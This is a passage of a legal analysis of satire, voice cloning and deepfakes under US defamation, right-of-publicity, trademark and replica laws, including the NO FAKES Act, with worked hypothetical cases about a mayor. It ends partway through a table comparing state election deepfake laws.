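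The Texas Supreme Court decided a harder case in 2004. A juvenile court judge, Darlene Whitten, had ordered a 13-year-old boy detained for a violent Halloween story he wrote for a school assignment. The Dallas Observer, an alternative weekly, responded with an invented news report in which Whitten jails a six-year-old girl for a book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. The article appeared under the heading "News" and had no disclaimer. Whitten and the district attorney, Bruce Isaacks, sued for libel.

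According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, those who believed it included several readers, a radio talk-show host and a university newspaper. A Texas appeals court concluded that a reasonable reader might believe it and allowed the case to continue.

In *New Times, Inc. v. Isaacks* (2004), Justice Jefferson reversed that decision. He thought the lower court had underestimated the reasonable reader, who is "no dullard". Such a reader would notice that officers had shackled the girl's ankles after reviewing a disciplinary record that included spraying a boy with pineapple juice. The article also featured a religious group called the God Fearing Opponents of Freedom, or GOOF, and a six-year-old with opinions on Salinger and Twain. No single clue had to be conclusive, because a reasonable reader would consider them together. Jefferson also took into account that the Observer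 had published satire under "News" before, and that the real boy's detention was already a national controversy. A disclaimer would have helped, he wrote, but would not necessarily have decided the case either way.

The plaintiffs objected that many people read only the first few paragraphs of an article. Jefferson replied that someone who judges a story on a sentence or two, out of context, is not a reasonable reader.

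His opinion also dealt with the problem of satirists who know that their stories are untrue. The lower court had applied the ordinary actual malice test and refused to consider whether the paper meant readers to believe the story, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Newspaper's second attempt to dismiss parody libel suit refused*. Under the Texas Supreme Court's version, summarised in LexPlug's *New Times, Inc. v. Isaacks*, an official must prove that the publisher knew, or recklessly disregarded, that people could reasonably take the article as stating actual facts. This test suits deepfakes better because the maker always knows that the recording is fake but may honestly expect everyone to recognise it as a joke.

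*Farah v. Esquire* (2013) gave satirists still more protection. Joseph Farah had published a book by Jerome Corsi claiming that Barack Obama was not eligible to be president. Shortly after Obama released his long-form birth certificate, Esquire's politics blog announced, under a headline that began with "BREAKING", that the book was being withdrawn and that Farah would pulp all 200,000 copies of the first printing and offer refunds. Ninety minutes later, according to Courthouse News, Esquire added a note calling the post satire "for those who didn't figure it out".

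Nothing in that announcement was physically impossible, since publishers do withdraw books. The federal appeals court in Washington relied on the post's style and on what its readers already knew. These readers followed politics closely and would have had to forget almost everything they knew about the two men's views to believe the story. Some had asked the plaintiffs if it was true, but the court replied that "it is the nature of satire that not everyone 'gets it' immediately", as quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal court upholds Esquire's birther article*. Verdict's *The Risks of Defamation on Blogs, Twitter, and Facebook* (2013) notes that the test concerns the reasonable reader, who may differ from the average one.

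The clues became subtler between *Pring* and *Farah*. Anyone can see that an event is physically impossible, but readers needed some political knowledge to recognize the Esquire post as satire. Clues that depend on background knowledge are also easier to lose. The pineapple juice stays in every copy of the article, but the Dallas Observer's reputation does not. Videos on social media often reach people who have never heard of the account they came from.

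### Parody that works by deceiving

Some satirists want their audience to be fooled, at least briefly. In 2016 Anthony Novak of Parma, Ohio, created a Facebook page that looked like the local police department's. One post announced that the department was hiring and strongly encouraged minorities not to apply. The page was online for about twelve hours, and around a dozen people called the police about it. Officers arrested Novak under a state law against using a computer to disrupt police work. He spent four days in jail, and a jury later acquitted him.

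Novak sued the city and the officers. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let most of the case go ahead and wrote that protection for parody does not depend on whether a few people are confused. In *Novak v. City of Parma* (2022), however, the court ruled for the officers. Novak had copied the real department's warning about the fake page onto his own page and deleted comments that gave the joke away. The judges thought the officers could reasonably have believed that those acts were unprotected, but they did not hold that the page itself was unprotected.

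The satirical newspaper The Onion urged the Supreme Court to take the case. In a brief written partly as a joke, it argued that parody works "by tricking people into thinking that it is real". Readers first trust a familiar form, such as a news report, then notice that the content is ridiculous and laugh at themselves for having trusted it. A label at the top identifying the piece as parody would ruin this effect. The Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

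The brief accurately describes much of The Onion's own work, and Jefferson described the Observer's article in similar terms. But the trick is not essential to parody. Hardly anyone believed, even for a moment, that Falwell had given Hustler that interview. The argument also depends on the audience eventually discovering the trick. A satirist who plants clues helps them do so, whereas Novak made it harder by deleting comments. His deletions are a reason to consider how a satirist treats people who are still confused, though they do not show that his page was a crime.

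### How many people are fooled

Anecdotes about misread satire are easy to find, and Jefferson collected several in a footnote. In one, a Beijing newspaper reported as fact an Onion story in which Congress threatened to leave Washington unless it got a new Capitol with a retractable roof. In another, a Michigan sheriff's department warned the public about telemarketing by al-Qaeda.

R. Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen measured the problem more systematically in *Too many people think satirical news is real* (2019). Every two weeks for six months, they identified ten of the most widely shared false political stories and asked a representative group of more than 800 Americans whether claims based on them were true. Some of the stories were satire. Eight of the 23 claims from the Babylon Bee, a conservative satire site, were each confidently believed by at least 15 percent of Republicans.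 Democrats were more often fooled by The Onion. Almost one in eight Democrats was certain that Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to Trump, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

These high rates do not show that as many people misread the articles, because respondents saw a plain summary of the claim without the headline, the site's name or the jokes. Some may also have guessed from what they already thought of the politician. The study is better evidence of what happens when a satirical claim circulates without its context.

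With deepfakes, people also have to judge whether the recording is authentic, and they are bad at it. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants in total. Average accuracy was 55.5 percent, when guessing would usually give about 50. It was 57 percent for video, 62 percent for audio and 53 percent for images, none reliably better than chance. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80 percent of the time, but recognised cloned voices as AI-made only about 60 percent of the time.

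In most such experiments, participants know that some of the material is fake, so they may be more suspicious than someone scrolling through a feed. But researchers often choose bland clips, without absurd details that would reveal the fakes. The software has also improved since these experiments. They still establish that a court should not expect a reasonable viewer to spot a deepfake from odd lip movements or a flat tone of voice. The clues that a realistic clip is parody have to come from what the person in it says or how the maker presents it.

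### Whose mistake should count

Suppose two million people watch a satirical deepfake of a senator and 3 percent of them believe it. That is 60,000 people, perhaps more than the margin in her next election. But the other 97 percent understood the joke, so a court would very probably find that a reasonable viewer would have too, and her defamation suit would fail.

Suppose that a malicious fake reaches only 100,000 people and 60 percent believe it. It also deceives 60,000 people, and it may do her as much damage. A law based on the number of deceived viewers would treat the two recordings alike. It would also punish satirists for being popular, because almost any joke fools someone if enough people see it. The first video would have fooled only 60 people if it had stopped at 2,000 views, and its maker could not have known how far it would spread. The reasonable-viewer test avoids these results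 because it depends on how a sensible person would react, which satirists can anticipate before they publish.

The senator bears the harm and gets no compensation for 60,000 people's mistake. She can publicly deny the video, and a denial is more likely to work when most of the audience already knows it was a joke. Leaving her without compensation seems fair, for the sake of keeping satire legal, when the share of people fooled is small, but it becomes harder to defend as that share grows. If 40 percent of viewers believed a video, a judge who called them all unreasonable would be applying a standard that much of the real public doesn't meet.

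Other areas of law pay more attention to actual audiences. Judges in trademark cases accept consumer surveys and have sometimes found infringement when about 15 percent of respondents were confused. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, may act against a claim that misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. Trademark and advertising law deal mainly with commercial speech, where a mistaken ban does less damage to public debate. Defamation law can also treat a statement as harmful to reputation even if only a substantial and respectable minority would think less of the plaintiff. But that rule concerns how people judge the plaintiff once they have understood the statement, while the parody test concerns whether they understood it.

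Courts could keep the reasonable-viewer test and still look at better evidence. A California court, which Jefferson quoted with approval, said that the question is not one for "taking a poll of readers", but the plaintiff in that case had offered statements from only a few people who missed a joke. Because a few people will miss any joke, a survey that showed a disputed recording to a representative sample, as it appeared in their feeds, would be much more informative. The survey should not decide the case by itself, but a judge who thinks a joke is obvious ought to hesitate if half the sample missed it. A survey could also have tested Rob Weissman's prediction that most people would believe the Harris video.

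The Observer published its article in November 1999 and did not win the lawsuit until September 2004. A satirist who expects years of litigation may not publish at all, so judges should dismiss a case early when the parody is plainly unbelievable, as the trial judge did in *Farah*.

### Deciding case B: the ostrich song

In case B, someone posts an unlabelled song in which the mayor's cloned voice promises to replace the city's buses with ostriches. The mayor is identifiable and the song is public, but she would lose a defamation case. No reasonable listener would think she had announced a real policy, because the plan is absurd and mayors do not usually announce policies in song. The missing label does not change this, since the Observer's article was also unlabelled and its humour was less obvious.

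Other listeners might realise that the ostriches are a joke but believe that the mayor recorded the song herself, since politicians do sometimes take part in comedy. The clone makes this mistake quite likely, but the mistake does not help her defamation claim, because people would merely think that she had a sense of humour. If the lyrics contained a racial insult, however, listeners could recognise the song as comedy and still think that she had agreed to sing it, which would injure her in the second way that *Masson* describes.

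Under *Hustler*, she could not avoid these problems by suing for emotional distress, because she is a public official. Whether she has a separate claim for the use of her voice depends on the right of publicity.

### Deciding case C: the captioned confession

In case C, a realistic video shows the mayor admitting that she took a bribe from a property developer, and its maker posts it with the caption "parody". Without the caption, the defamation case would be strong. The video accuses an identifiable official of a specific crime, and its maker knows that she never confessed. Nothing in the video suggests a joke, because officials do take bribes and occasionally confess, and viewers cannot be expected to notice that the footage is synthetic.

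The defence therefore depends almost entirely on a one-word label. Under *Pring* and *Isaacks*, a label is only one clue among several, and the label in *Hustler* accompanied a story that nobody would have believed anyway. Still, a clear caption directly beside the video should usually be enough for a reasonable viewer to understand that the confession is staged. The caption would be much less effective if viewers had to click to see it, or if the account normally posted real news.

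A viewer may understand that the confession is staged and still conclude that the mayor took the money, because satire often exaggerates something true. *Milkovich* is relevant because a court can check whether she took a bribe, and the word "parody" does not cancel an accusation any more than "in my opinion" does. If the mayor had just approved a controversial project by the developer, and the post referred to it, viewers could take the video as a harsh comment on a decision they knew about. She would have a much better case if the post hinted at secret evidence of a payment.

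On the facts given, the maker should win. The caption is visible, and nothing in the post says that a bribe took place. The mayor must also prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Under the Texas version of the rule, she would have to show that the maker knew people could reasonably take the post as fact, or consciously disregarded that risk. The caption is good evidence that he tried to prevent that misreading. This case is closer than case B, and the result applies only to the original post, because a copy without the caption lacks the main reason for protecting the video.

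## The right of publicity and digital replicas

The mayor in case B has no defamation claim over the ostrich song, but using her voice without permission can itself violate her right of publicity. The details differ by state, but a plaintiff must typically prove that the defendant used her name, voice, face or another recognisable part of her identity without her consent, for a purpose the law covers, usually advertising or trade. She does not have to prove that the defendant said anything false, deceived anyone or damaged her reputation, so even an accurate and flattering advertisement can infringe the right. US law does not recognise defamation of the dead, but in many states a celebrity's heirs can license her face for decades after her death.

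The right of publicity has two histories. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, a teenager whose portrait a flour company had put on thousands of posters without her permission. The decision was so unpopular that the legislature passed a privacy law the next year, which survives as sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law. Roberson's complaint supports a right for everyone not to appear in other people's advertisements. The name "right of publicity" comes from a 1953 dispute between two chewing-gum companies over photographs of baseball players. The players welcomed fame but wanted to be paid for it, which supports a property right that mostly benefits celebrities. The new laws on digital replicas, meaning realistic computer-made versions of a person's voice or likeness, draw on both histories.

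A right of publicity claim does not require deception, so the right does not by itself distinguish fraud from satire. Courts have had to limit the right to protect satire, and they disagree about how.

### A cannonball, a singer and a robot

The US Supreme Court has decided only one case on the right of publicity, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977). Hugo Zacchini performed as a human cannonball at an Ohio fair. A television reporter filmed his entire act of about 15 seconds, although Zacchini had asked him not to, and the station showed it on the evening news. The Court held, five to four, that the First Amendment did not protect the station from paying damages. People who could watch the entire act at home had less reason to buy a ticket, so the broadcast threatened Zacchini's living much as copyright infringement threatens an author's.

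*Zacchini* is a good precedent for a singer whose fans stream AI-made songs in her voice instead of her own recordings. It is much weaker support for a senator who objects to a sketch, because the sketch does not replace anything she sells. The station in *Zacchini* had also shown real footage, so the Court had no reason to consider imitations.

The leading case on imitation is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. When her agent refused, the agency hired one of her former backup singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. The agency had permission to use the song, and the commercial did not show Midler or mention her name. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that an advertiser who deliberately imitates a professional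 singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product commits a wrong under California law. A jury awarded Midler $400,000. An advertiser who uses software to clone such a voice for a commercial is doing the same thing.

Four years later, in *White v. Samsung*, the same court went much further. Samsung had run a humorous advertisement set in the future, in which a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery stood beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*. Vanna White, who turned the letters on that show, sued. The judges agreed that the robot was not her "likeness" under California's statute, but they let her claim proceed under the state's judge-made law because the advertisement as a whole evoked her identity. They gave little weight to Samsung's parody defence because the advertisement's main message was to buy Samsung's video recorders.

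When the full court declined to rehear the case in 1993, Judge Alex Kozinski dissented, objecting that the ruling made it unlawful for an advertiser merely to remind people of a celebrity. The ad did not use White's name, face or voice, and it brought her to mind mostly through the game-show set, which she did not own. Copyright law allows fair use, including for parody, but the panel had created a property right with no such exception. Kozinski thought too much protection of this kind harms culture as much as too little, because artists and comedians work with material that others have made famous.

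Kozinski was right about the robot, which nobody could have mistaken for White. His objection is weaker against a realistic voice clone, because the maker takes the voice itself and listeners may think its owner agreed to the recording. The dissent now matters mainly as a warning to legislators against defining "replica" too broadly.

### Four tests for expressive works

Films, games, songs and comic books often earn money, so a court cannot separate advertising from art by asking whether the defendant profited. Judges have developed several tests for expressive works that use real people.

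California's transformative use test is the most influential. In *Comedy III Productions v. Saderup* (2001), an artist sold T-shirts and prints of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. The state supreme court borrowed the idea of transformative use from copyright law and asked whether the celebrity's likeness is one of the raw materials of an original work or is the "very sum and substance" of it. The drawing was skilful but literal, so the artist lost. In 2003 the same court protected a comic book that turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into villains who were half human and half worm.

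Two federal appeals courts applied this test to video games in 2013, in *Hart v. Electronic Arts* and a similar case brought by the quarterback Sam Keller. Electronic Arts had put unnamed players in its college football games who matched real ones in details such as height, weight and shirt number. Both courts ruled for the athletes because the games showed them doing what had made them famous, even though users could change a player's appearance. A judge dissented in each case, arguing that the court should have considered the creativity of the whole game instead of focusing on the players.

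Missouri uses a predominant-purpose test, which its Supreme Court adopted in 2003 in a case about a comic book that named a mafia boss after Tony Twist, a hockey player known for fighting. Under the test, a product that predominantly exploits the commercial value of someone's identity infringes the right of publicity even if it also contains some expression. A jury later awarded Twist $15 million. The test requires a judge or jury to decide whether a work is mainly art or mainly commerce, but a jury that dislikes the work may well choose commerce.

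The relatedness test, from *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), protects artists more. In that case, the dancer Ginger Rogers objected to Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred*, about two Italian performers who imitate her and Fred Astaire. The Second Circuit held that her publicity claim would fail unless the title was wholly unrelated to the film or was a disguised advertisement. Political deepfakes, including malicious hoaxes, nearly always pass this test because they are about the people they imitate.

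Finally, some judges treat the right like any other content-based restriction on speech. Jeffrey Sarver, an army bomb-disposal expert, claimed that the main character of the film *The Hurt Locker* was based on his life. In *Sarver v. Chartier* (2016), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and ruled for the filmmakers. It distinguished the earlier cases partly because Sarver, unlike Zacchini or Keller, had never tried to make money from his identity. Two years later, a California appeals court ordered the dismissal of a suit by the actress Olivia de Havilland over her portrayal by Catherine Zeta-Jones in the television series *Feud*. The court said that a person portrayed in such a work "does not own history". If living people could veto their portrayals, filmmakers would have to buy permission from everyone they wanted to criticise.

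In de Havilland's case, however, viewers knew they were watching another actress, Zeta-Jones, in costume. A court could accept the whole opinion and still hesitate over a series that used an AI copy of de Havilland's own face.

### Transformative use and realistic imitation

The transformative-use test works best when the artist visibly changes the person, and works badly when the imitation has to be realistic. In the Harris video, Christopher Kohls matched Kamala Harris's voice as closely as he could because the joke was that she seemed to be confessing what her critics already believed. If a court compared only the voices, as the majorities in the football cases compared only the players, it would find that he had transformed nothing. He would have had a stronger defence if he had visibly changed her, for example by giving her the body of a worm, but that would have changed the joke.

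A court could instead look at the whole work. *Comedy III* recognised that a creative contribution may take the form of lampooning or social criticism, and Kohls wrote a new script for Harris. This reading protects the Harris video, but it is too broad. The fake confession in case C also has an entirely new script, so it would be protected even if its maker had posted it without a caption, intending to convince voters that the mayor took a bribe. However a court applies the test, the result does not depend on whether the work deceives anyone. Judges designed the test to stop people selling a celebrity's image as merchandise, and it still does that reasonably well.

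The test's legal basis has also become less secure. *Comedy III* took the idea from copyright law and cited Andy Warhol's celebrity portraits as an example of transformative art. In 2023 the US Supreme Court narrowed transformative use in copyright, ruling against Warhol's foundation over a portrait of the musician Prince. That ruling does not bind California on the right of publicity, but lawyers can no longer assume the two areas of law will develop together.

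### The cloned voice actors

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, sued Lovo, a company that sells AI-made narration, in 2024 over clones of their voices. *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (Oetken, 2025) sets out their allegations. Anonymous users of Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work, hired them to record scripts, paying Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400. One user assured Lehrman that the recordings were for internal research only. The other told Sage that hers were test scripts for radio advertisements and would be used only internally. The actors allege that both users turned out to work for Lovo.

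The actors later listened to a podcast with an AI narrator and recognised Lehrman's voice. Lovo had been selling it to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". It had also played Sage's real and cloned voices side by side when pitching to investors.

On July 10, 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken let the publicity claims continue under sections 50 and 51. *Iconic Voices and AI* (2025) quotes these sections as forbidding the use of a person's voice or likeness without written consent "for advertising purposes, or for the purposes of trade". Lovo argued that because the legislature had recently protected digital replicas of dead performers, it must have meant to leave out the living. Oetken disagreed, according to Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), because the older law already covered living people, and a voice clone that listeners recognise represents a person's identity just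 as a photograph does. The claims for breach of contract and under the state's consumer protection law also survived, according to Tushnet's *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025), but most of the copyright and trademark claims did not.

The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, so Oetken assumed that the allegations were true and did not find Lovo liable. It is still useful to other plaintiffs because neither actor was a household name and Oetken applied a 1903 statute to voice cloning without waiting for the legislature. The free speech question was also easy because Lovo was not commenting on Lehrman or anyone else. It was selling his voice as a cheaper substitute for hiring him, which is close to what the television station did to Zacchini.

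### The George Carlin special

The estate of the comedian George Carlin brought a harder case. In January 2024, more than 15 years after his death, the podcast *Dudesy* released an hour-long special called *George Carlin: I'm Glad I'm Dead*. It featured jokes about mass shootings, reality television and AI, told in a voice like Carlin's. The special opened with a statement that it was an AI's impersonation of Carlin, so few listeners can have mistaken it for a lost recording. The estate sued in California for copyright infringement and for violating Carlin's publicity rights. A spokeswoman for Will Sasso, one of the two hosts, then said that his co-host, Chad Kultgen, had written the whole script.

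The parties settled that spring. The podcasters agreed to remove the special and not to use Carlin's voice or likeness again without the estate's approval, so no court ruled on their defences.

The special satirized America in an imitation of Carlin's voice. It was not much of a parody, because it hardly commented on Carlin himself. Human impressionists have always used other people's voices for satire like this, and an hour of Carlin impressions in a comedy club would probably not have produced a lawsuit. But the estate sells recordings of Carlin's stand-up, and an imitation that sounds like him and lasts as long as one of his specials competes with them directly. Under *Comedy III*, the estate could have argued that the imitation was the sum and substance of the work. The podcasters would have replied that an hour of new jokes is a substantial creative contribution. I expect the outcome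 would have depended on whether people listened for the jokes or for Carlin, which a judge cannot easily determine.

### Replica laws in Tennessee, California and New York

Legislators have since written laws specifically about digital replicas. Older publicity statutes mostly cover advertising and merchandise. Several of the new laws also cover songs, films and videos, so they rely much more on exemptions to protect satire.

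Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice, whether real or simulated. It applies to advertising, to anyone who publishes or performs a person's voice or likeness knowing that the person did not authorise it, and to some makers of cloning tools. Its exemptions include news, satire and parody, but only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment". This clause gives satirists no protection beyond what the Constitution already provides, but in theory it prevents the statute from restricting more speech than the Constitution allows.

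California passed two narrower laws in 2024. AB 1836 forbids people to make or distribute a digital replica of a dead celebrity in a film, video or sound recording without the heirs' consent, and violators owe at least $10,000. The law would have given the Carlin estate a clearer claim, although it also exempts satire. Under AB 2602, a contract clause that lets a company use a replica for work a performer would otherwise have done in person is unenforceable if it does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. A law like this needs no exemption for parody because it leaves people free to publish what they like and only stops companies from relying on consent that the performer did not understand.

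New York has a similar contract law, in force since January 2025. The state's 2020 statute on dead performers covered replicas in scripted films and live musical performances. As first enacted, it applied only when the public was likely to think that someone had authorised the replica. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that strengthened the heirs' right to refuse. A companion law requires advertisers to disclose their use of "synthetic performers", but that term excludes recognisable real people.

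### The NO FAKES Act

Congress has considered a national right since 2023. Senators and representatives introduced the fourth version of the NO FAKES Act on May 20, 2026, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. Film studios, record companies, the actors' union, OpenAI and Google supported the 2025 version, according to Haynes Boone's *As Deepfakes Proliferate Legal Protections Struggle to Keep Pace* (2025). In June the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the new bill (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026) and sent an amended text to the full Senate.

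The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give every person a property right in digital replicas of their voice and appearance. A digital replica is a "highly realistic" computer-made representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual. The bill therefore doesn't cover cartoons or Samsung's robot. The right would last for 10 years after death, and heirs who kept using the person's likeness could renew it for up to 70. While the person is alive, a licence could last no more than 10 years and would have to describe the intended uses.

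Under the bill, someone who shares a replica with the public would be liable if they knew that it was an unauthorised replica or deliberately avoided finding out, even if they did not intend to deceive anyone or make money. Making a replica and keeping it private would not lead to liability. An individual would owe $5,000 per work or the victim's actual losses plus any profits, whichever is greater. A company that is not an online service would owe at least $25,000. The bill also covers some products designed for making replicas of particular people.

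It exempts replicas in "bona fide" commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, if the use is "consistent with the public interest". Other exemptions cover genuine news reports, documentary and biographical works, and fleeting uses. None of them applies to sexually explicit replicas.

Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that the bill would make it easier to suppress lawful speech. The bill's takedown procedure gives some support to this argument. An online service that receives a valid complaint must remove the material promptly to be sure of avoiding liability. To get a video restored, a satirist must send a counter-notice with a notarised signature, explain under penalty of perjury why an exemption applies, and agree that she can be sued in federal court.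 The service may then restore the video, but only after at least 14 days. By then, satire about a recent debate will have lost much of its relevance, and a video removed in late October will miss the election.

The bill sets a penalty of at least $25,000 for complainants who knowingly misrepresent that no exemption applies, including those who fail to consider the exemptions in good faith. That should deter some frivolous complaints. But a politician's lawyer who considers the satire exemption and honestly decides that the video is not satire would not face the penalty. The rules on legal fees also favour complainants, because a plaintiff who wins always recovers fees, while a satirist who wins recovers them only if the plaintiff did not sue in good faith.

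On September 30, Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's sponsors, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). He had voted for the bill in committee but worried that it might cover The Onion's satire or the AI-made images and videos that President Trump often shares. Blackburn denied that the bill threatened free speech, and her co-sponsor Chris Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz offered to keep working on it with Blackburn.

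If the bill passed, much of the state law would remain. It would override state claims about replicas in expressive works, except those that existed on January 2, 2025. This exception would preserve the ELVIS Act and both California laws, but not New York's amendment of December 2025. The bill would also leave state laws on sexual and election-related replicas in place.

### What happens to the exemptions when viewers are deceived

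Suppose someone posts a satirical replica and most viewers think it is real. The laws differ less than their wording suggests.

| Law | Exemption for parody, commentary and news | Effect of deceiving viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | News, and "comment, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody", as far as the First Amendment protects them | Ends the exemption for audiovisual works that portray people as themselves, but not expressly the one for parody or news |
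| California's AB 1836 | News, and the same list of purposes as in Tennessee | Ends the exemption for documentary and biographical works if the maker intended it; no such condition for parody or news |
| California's AB 2602 | None, because it only regulates contracts | None |
| New York's 2020 law on dead performers | Parody, satire, commentary, criticism and newsworthy works | As first enacted, deception about authorisation was necessary for liability |
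| NO FAKES Act (bill) | "Bona fide" news, commentary, satire and parody | Ends the exemption for documentary and biographical works, whatever the maker intended; no such condition for parody or news |

So a documentary that uses a replica of a dead president may lose its protection if viewers mistake the scene for archive footage, but no law in the table expressly removes protection from a parody that fools people. The defamation cases similarly protect satire even when some readers miss the joke. The lack of an express rule also leaves a gap, because anyone who makes a malicious fake can call it satire afterwards.

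The words "bona fide" in the federal bill might fill the gap. A court could decide that a man was not engaged in genuine parody, whatever he called it, if he wanted viewers to believe a fake confession. I think this reading, which looks at his purpose, is the best one available. But the bill does not define the phrase, and "consistent with the public interest" is worse because a judge could read it as permission to decide whether a joke is good enough to protect, which the Supreme Court refused to let jurors do in Jerry Falwell's case. Congress could avoid the problem by deleting those words and stating that the exemption does not cover a replica whose maker intended viewers to take it for a real recording.

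The ostrich song in case B should be safe under any of these rules. Most older publicity laws do not cover a song that doesn't advertise anything. The ELVIS Act and the federal bill do cover songs, but this one should be safe because it is plainly satire about a politician. The mayor could still send a takedown notice under the federal bill, and the singer would then have to decide whether the song was worth getting a document notarized to contest it.

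### Trademark law and confusion about endorsement

Trademark law, by contrast, protects marks that identify a product's source, and the owner can generally sue only if another seller's use is likely to confuse buyers about who made or sponsors the product. The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, also allows false endorsement claims, which treat a person's identity as the trademark. Oetken mentioned cases about Bruce Lee T-shirts and an advertisement with a Woody Allen lookalike.

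Lovo had argued that a voice can never qualify as a trademark and that only celebrities may sue. Oetken rejected both arguments because the test is whether consumers are likely to be confused. Lehrman and Sage still lost this part of the case because their voices were the product itself rather than a mark identifying where it came from. Subscribers who chose "Kyle Snow" had little reason to think Paul Lehrman was endorsing anything, and most would never have heard of him. The separate false advertising claim also failed, according to *Iconic Voices and AI*, because the court saw no real consumer confusion and no resulting injury.

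In *Jack Daniel's Properties v. VIP Products* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a squeaky dog toy called Bad Spaniels, which VIP sold in the shape of a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle with jokes about dog excrement on the label. A lower court had protected the toy under the trademark half of *Rogers v. Grimaldi*, which shields artistic works from most claims unless they explicitly mislead people about their source. The justices unanimously held that this protection does not apply when a company uses someone else's trademark as a brand for its own goods. Courts then apply the ordinary test of whether the use is likely to confuse buyers. The justices added that parody still matters under that test, because a successful parody makes clear that it is mocking the original and so is less likely to cause confusion.

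This approach gives sensible results for replicas. A comedian who clones a talk-show host's voice for a sketch is not using it as a brand, but someone who launches a podcast under the host's name and in the host's voice probably is. Parody needs no exemption, because the more effective it is, the weaker the claim against it. This is an advantage over the replica laws, which let a plaintiff win even if no one is confused and leave the satirist to fit within a list of exemptions.

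Trademark law covers only a small part of the problem. It concerns buyers and sellers, so it does not help a politician whose fake confession circulates on social media unless someone uses it to sell something. Trademark owners can also bring some claims without showing that buyers were confused. After the Bad Spaniels case returned to the trial court, the judge found in 2025 that buyers were unlikely to be confused but still ruled against VIP because the jokes tarnished a famous brand.

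### Deciding case D: the mattress advertisement

In case D, a shop runs an advertisement in which the mayor's cloned voice recommends its mattresses. She should win because the shop used her voice to sell a product without her consent, which is the central example of what the right of publicity forbids. Her claim does not depend on whether the mattresses are good or whether the advertisement harms her reputation with voters. She also does not have to prove actual malice, because her claim is not about a damaging falsehood.

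The First Amendment gives the shop little defense. The advertisement does not comment on her work as mayor, and it misleads customers into thinking she endorsed the product. The Constitution does not protect misleading commercial advertising.

The mayor's exact claim against the shop depends on the state. New York's statute is the simplest basis because it covers any living person's voice in an advertisement, and Judge Oetken has applied it to voice clones. A court applying *Midler* would have to extend a rule about famous professional singers to a local politician, which seems a modest step, since the shop presumably chose her voice because local customers would recognise it. She could also claim false endorsement under the Lanham Act. Her damages might be small because mayors do not usually sell endorsements, but a court could order the shop to stop using her voice.

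The shop's liability could also depend on what it knew. If an advertising agency had shown it a forged consent form, the shop would not be liable under the federal bill unless it had deliberately avoided learning the truth. In New York it would still owe compensation, because knowledge there affects only punitive damages.

If the advertisement instead said clearly, "This is an AI imitation, and the mayor has never tried our mattresses," customers would no longer be confused, and the Lanham Act claim would probably fail. The publicity claim would survive in most states because it does not depend on confusion, and the federal bill expressly rules out a disclaimer as a defence. This result is harder to justify, because the remaining injury is that the shop used her voice to attract attention without paying for it. Kozinski would have asked why that should be illegal when the shop could have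 hired a human impressionist to make the same joke on a stage.

A political joke would make the case closer still. In 1997 *New York* magazine bought bus advertisements that described it as possibly the only good thing in the city that Mayor Rudy Giuliani had not taken credit for. Giuliani objected to the use of his name, and the transit authority removed them. The Second Circuit ruled for the magazine, mainly because the authority had suppressed the speech in advance without adequate safeguards. The advertisements promoted a magazine, but they also mocked a politician known for taking credit. If the mattress shop's clone complained that she slept better in council meetings, the shop would have a similar argument. Its argument would be weaker than the magazine's, because people might believe the cloned woman had really said the line, while nobody who read the bus advertisements thought Giuliani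 had written them.

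## Election deepfake laws in court

Most laws on election deepfakes cover lies, damaging accusations and jokes, so judges reviewing them have had to apply several areas of free speech law at once. The table compares the four laws at the centre of the litigation, quoting the statutes where their wording mattered.

| | California, AB 2839 | Hawaii, Act 191 | Minnesota, section 609.771 | Montana, SB 25 |
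|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Digital media that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record" and shows a candidate, an official or voting equipment | A digital "advertisement" that would make a reasonable viewer believe someone did or said what they did not | A "deep fake" that a reasonable person would believe, shared without the consent of the person shown | AI-made campaign material that depicts a candidate or party |
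| Time window | 120 days before an election; also 60 days after it for fakes of election officials or equipment | From early February of each even-numbered year to the general election | At first, 90 days before an election; since 2024, 90 days before a party convention or once absentee voting starts | 60 days before an election |
| Mental state | Knowing distribution "with malice", meaning knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard for the truth | Recklessness about distributing the media and about "the risk of harming" a candidate or changing votes | At first, "knows or reasonably should know" it is fake; since 2024, knowledge or recklessness. Also intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | Intent to damage a candidate's or party's reputation, or to "otherwise deceive a voter" |
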